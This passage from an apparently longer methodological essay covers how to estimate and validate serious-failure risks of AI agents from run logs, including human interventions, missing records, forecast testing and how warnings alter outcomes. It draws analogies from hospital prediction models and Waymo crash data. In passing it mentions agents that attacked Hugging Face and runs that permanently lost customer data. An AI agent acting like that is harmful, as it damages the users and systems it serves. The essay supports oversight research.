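| Complete log, before step 4 | 38% | 97% |
| Half of takeovers deleted, no correction | 20% | 41% |
| Corrected with the right recording rate | 38% | 97% |
| Corrected with a wrong rate of 80% | 25% | 72% |

The correct recording rate is 53%, slightly more than half, because some failed runs had several takeovers, at least one of which remained in the log. The corrected interval properly reflects the uncertainty, but it is wide. A typical damaged log has a recorded takeover before 8 of the 40 failures, which gives a corrected interval of 17% to 67%, compared with 23% to 54% from a typical complete log.

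More data would make the uncorrected analysis worse. With 400 failures in each log, its intervals would be much narrower but still centred on 20%, so almost no interval would contain the true share.

The simulation tests only the problems that the analyst thought to include. Its deletions don't depend on how the run ended, but in real logs they often do, so the analyst should repeat the simulation with other deletion patterns. The simulated tasks should also vary in difficulty, because a mix of difficulties can look like a falling hazard. Zhao simulated tasks that differed in difficulty but each had a constant hazard, and then fitted a Weibull curve, a standard survival curve whose shape parameter is 1 for a constant hazard and lower for a falling one. The fitted shape was 0.532.

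Zhao ran a similar check on his own test for falling hazards, which uses pairs of runs. With a constant hazard and half-hour tasks, the test should give 60 minutes. It would give 66 minutes if harder tasks were more likely to enter the data, and about 100 if easier tasks were. Either result would look like a falling hazard. Bouke's estimator has had little testing, just one small run with a local model to confirm that the calculation worked.

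### Testing a forecast on later months

An estimator that passes these checks may still forecast badly. To test its forecasts, the analyst fits the model to earlier months and records its predictions for later months before looking at their data. Splitting the runs at random would make the test too easy, because runs from the same incident would appear in both the fitting data and the test data. With an even random split, for example, the model would be fitted to about 350 of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face and tested on the other 350. The analyst should also wait long enough before scoring the predictions to include failures that are discovered late.

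A warning score also needs a rule for when to make each prediction. Sherman, Gurm and colleagues found in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction* (2018) that the choice of when to predict and how far ahead can greatly change how well a hospital model appears to perform. An analyst who scores failed runs five minutes before the failure uses a moment nobody could have picked in advance. Scoring every run at every tenth step avoids this problem.

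A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so about 2% of runs with a predicted failure risk of 2% should fail. Calibration is hard to check when there are few failures. In each row below, the number of failures was 60% of the number forecast.

| Predicted | Observed | Chance of that many or fewer if the forecast is right | 95% interval for observed / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
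| 5 | 3 | 27% | 0.12 to 1.75 |
| 20 | 12 | 4% | 0.31 to 1.05 |
| 100 | 60 | Under 0.01% | 0.46 to 0.77 |

An analyst learns almost nothing from testing a forecast of 5 failures, because even if the forecast were twice as high as it should be, it would fail a test at the 5% level only 29% of the time. A forecast of 20 that was too high by the same factor would fail 79% of the time, so testing it can give reason to doubt it. Reporting that a forecast passed is therefore of little use unless the report also gives the number of failures predicted.

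These probabilities assume that failures are independent. If failures come in incidents of four, 12 failures against 20 predicted amounts to 3 incidents against 5, and the chance of a count this low when the estimate is correct rises from 4% to 27%.

The prior-intervention share is even harder to test. Suppose the forecast is 30% and the later months contain ten failures. Even if the forecast is correct, there is a 2.8% chance that none of the ten followed an intervention. The intervention-first probability is much easier to test because interventions are common. If a forecast of 5% is correct, an intervention will nearly always come first in between 940 and 1,060 of 20,000 later runs. A company can and should check this, but an accurate forecast for interventions is not evidence that its failure forecast is right.

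### When people act on the warning

A correct risk estimate can look wrong when people act on it to prevent failures. Suppose a company's model flags 1,000 runs a month as having a 2% risk of serious failure, and 20 of them fail in a month when nobody sees the warnings. The company then shows the warnings to reviewers, who stop the dangerous actions, and only 4 flagged runs fail. If 20 failures were still expected, the chance of seeing 4 or fewer would be about 1 in 59,000, so a routine calibration check would reject the model.

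Refitting the model to the latest data could be dangerous. The refitted model would give the flagged runs a risk of 0.4%. If the company reviews only runs above 1%, it would stop reviewing them, and the 20 failures a month would return.

Hospitals have had this problem for longer. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the better a model and the treatments it prompts are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate. They warn that refitting the model may not be the best response, and recommend including the interventions in the model and monitoring it closely.

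Past treatment can distort a model through its training data, as with the failure detector trained on stopped runs in the previous section. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) credits Paxton and colleagues (2013) with describing this bias in medicine. A hospital that relied only on a risk score from such a model might stop treating the patients whom timely treatment had made look safe.

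Replying to Lenert and colleagues in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) agree about the problem and about monitoring, but argue that modelling the interventions directly is not enough. They say a model meant to prompt an intervention should predict the risk if nobody intervenes. In the example, that risk stays at 2% after the reviews begin, so the model would not need to change. Their argument seems right, but predicting this risk makes validation harder, because the company would need the replays or the assumptions about comparable runs described in the previous section.

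Dyagilev and Saria's model learns from clinicians' judgements about which of two moments was more severe, rather than from adverse events. These judgements depend less on who received treatment. Engineers could compare moments from agents' runs in the same way. The comparisons would rank moments by danger, but converting the ranking into a probability of failure would still require data on outcomes.

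Akhil Vaid and colleagues used data on 130,000 intensive-care admissions to simulate the effects of repeatedly updating predictive models. According to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023), a model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after retraining, so it wrongly flagged more of the patients who survived. No updating method worked in every scenario. The study also covered how one model can disturb another, according to University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* A company that uses both an automatic filter and a warning score could have the same problem, since each changes the data used to fit the other.

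A model can also stay accurate while its use causes harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the patients a model predicts will live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who no longer receive it die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's measured accuracy improves. A company could cause the same problem by withdrawing reviewers from tasks that a model predicts will fail anyway.

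They also prove that, under their assumptions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after people start using it is useless for decisions. If the outcomes in every risk group stay the same, either nobody's treatment changed or the change made no difference. The result covers a simplified case where the old policy treated everyone alike, but the same reasoning applies to agents. If a company introduces warnings and its old forecast of serious failures remains perfectly calibrated, the warnings probably aren't preventing any.

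One remedy is to test the warnings before showing them to anyone. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that predicts critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit and ran for 90 days without showing staff its alerts. Only 4% of the alerts were correct. An agent's warning score could also run without users seeing it. Users would still intervene for their own reasons, so this would test the forecast under existing supervision but wouldn't measure the risk without supervision.

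To learn whether warnings reduce harm, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers have access to the model, then comparing their patients' outcomes. A company could randomise teams rather than single runs, because a reviewer who has seen warnings on some runs may behave differently on others. The previous section's estimate of 30,000 runs per group assumed independent runs, so randomising teams would require more. With 500 runs per team and a correlation of 0.001 between runs in the same team, each group would need about 45,000 runs.

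### New models, users and rules

An estimate can pass all of these tests at one company and still be wrong at another. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it at a large academic centre, it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026). Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it rated the patient with sepsis as higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

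For agents, it helps to ask which parts of the estimate a change affects. A new user group, for example, may bring different tasks. In the previous section's example, 950 of the 100,000 runs had write access to a live database, and 35 of the 40 serious failures happened in those runs. A new team that needs write access in 10% of its runs should expect about 373 failures in 100,000 runs, even if the agent and its users behave as before on each kind of task. The company can calculate this correction from its existing log.

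If that team also turned off every opportunity to intervene, the expected number would be about 1,000, assuming the write-access runs that users left alone are representative of the rest. A new oversight policy might also change how many interventions the log captures, so the company would have to repeat the planted tests.

A new model can change the hazards of completion and failure, and users may then change how often they intervene. Little except the recording rates is likely to carry over from the old model. The company may not even know about the change. Zhao and colleagues note that logs stop being representative if someone alters a tool, the software that serves the model, or the model behind an unchanged name. A log should therefore record the exact version of each, and a forecast should apply only to those versions until someone has tested it on new ones.

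Their experiment with stricter gates is a good example of such a test. Before the live runs, they registered the largest error they would accept, 1.5 percentage points in the share of runs with harm, and both predictions were within it. Without a limit set in advance, researchers can easily call almost any result close enough. But for serious failures at a rate of 0.04%, the limit would have to be hundreds of times smaller.

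### Takeovers and later driverless crashes

Removing the driver from an automated vehicle, which is about as large a change in oversight as possible, offers an ideal test of such estimates. An analyst could use test drivers' takeovers to predict how often the vehicles would crash without them, then compare the prediction with the actual crash rate after the drivers are removed.

In its published figures, Waymo instead compares its driverless crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues built such benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matched to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. This comparison is relevant to whether the vehicles are safer than human drivers, but it doesn't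 test whether takeovers predicted the crashes.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (55 fewer) than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed (357 fewer). That works out to about 3 serious crashes instead of 58, and about 78 airbag crashes instead of 435.

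Serious crashes are rare even over this much driving. In an earlier update, at 170 million miles, Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes. With 58 expected, the difference between 92% and 95% is fewer than two crashes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reports that Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. Average human drivers would also have had none 30% of the time, so the Atlanta result by itself is little evidence that Waymo is safer.

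The simulations that Schwall and colleagues ran after takeovers in 2019 allow a rough version of the missing comparison. In about 6.2 million miles, they found 8 actual or simulated contacts severe enough to set off an airbag. At that rate, 271 million driverless miles would have produced about 350 airbag crashes (95% interval roughly 150 to 690), but the actual number was about 78.

The gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the simulations were wrong. Waymo had years to improve its software after 2019, and it expanded from the Phoenix area to other cities. The simulations may also have counted collisions that other drivers would have avoided. A fair test would be to predict the crash rate shortly before the safety drivers leave, for the same software on the same roads, and then count crashes until the next major update. At a rate of 78 airbag crashes in 271 million miles,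 a fleet would have to drive about 70 million miles to have 20 such crashes.

### What a published estimate should report

Bouke's minimum list for incident reports includes whether the agent could have completed its task within its permitted scope, and whether it had a way to stop and used it. It also covers what allowed the harm, how many agents took part and how they communicated, and when the event happened, was detected and was disclosed. An estimate from many runs needs more information, shown here for the prior-intervention share in the invented log of 100,000 runs.

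| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Probability and window | Share of serious failures with an intervention earlier in the same run |
| Severity threshold, and when the analyst set it | Permanent loss of customer data, set before anyone read the runs |
| Counts | 12 of 40 failures |
| Exposure | 100,000 runs, with dates and exact model and software versions |
| Interval and dependence | 17% to 47% if failures are independent, or 7% to 65% if they came from ten incidents of four |
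| Disputed labels | Two coders differed on 6 of the 40, so the share could be 25% to 40% |
| Missing records | Recording rate for each kind of intervention, with the number planted |
| Estimator check | How often the interval contained the true value in simulated logs, and which records the simulation deleted |
| Forecast test | Failures predicted and observed in later months, with the date of the prediction |
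| Use of warnings | Whether anyone saw or acted on the forecast during the test |
| Limits of use | Tasks, users and oversight rules in the log, and any that have changed since |
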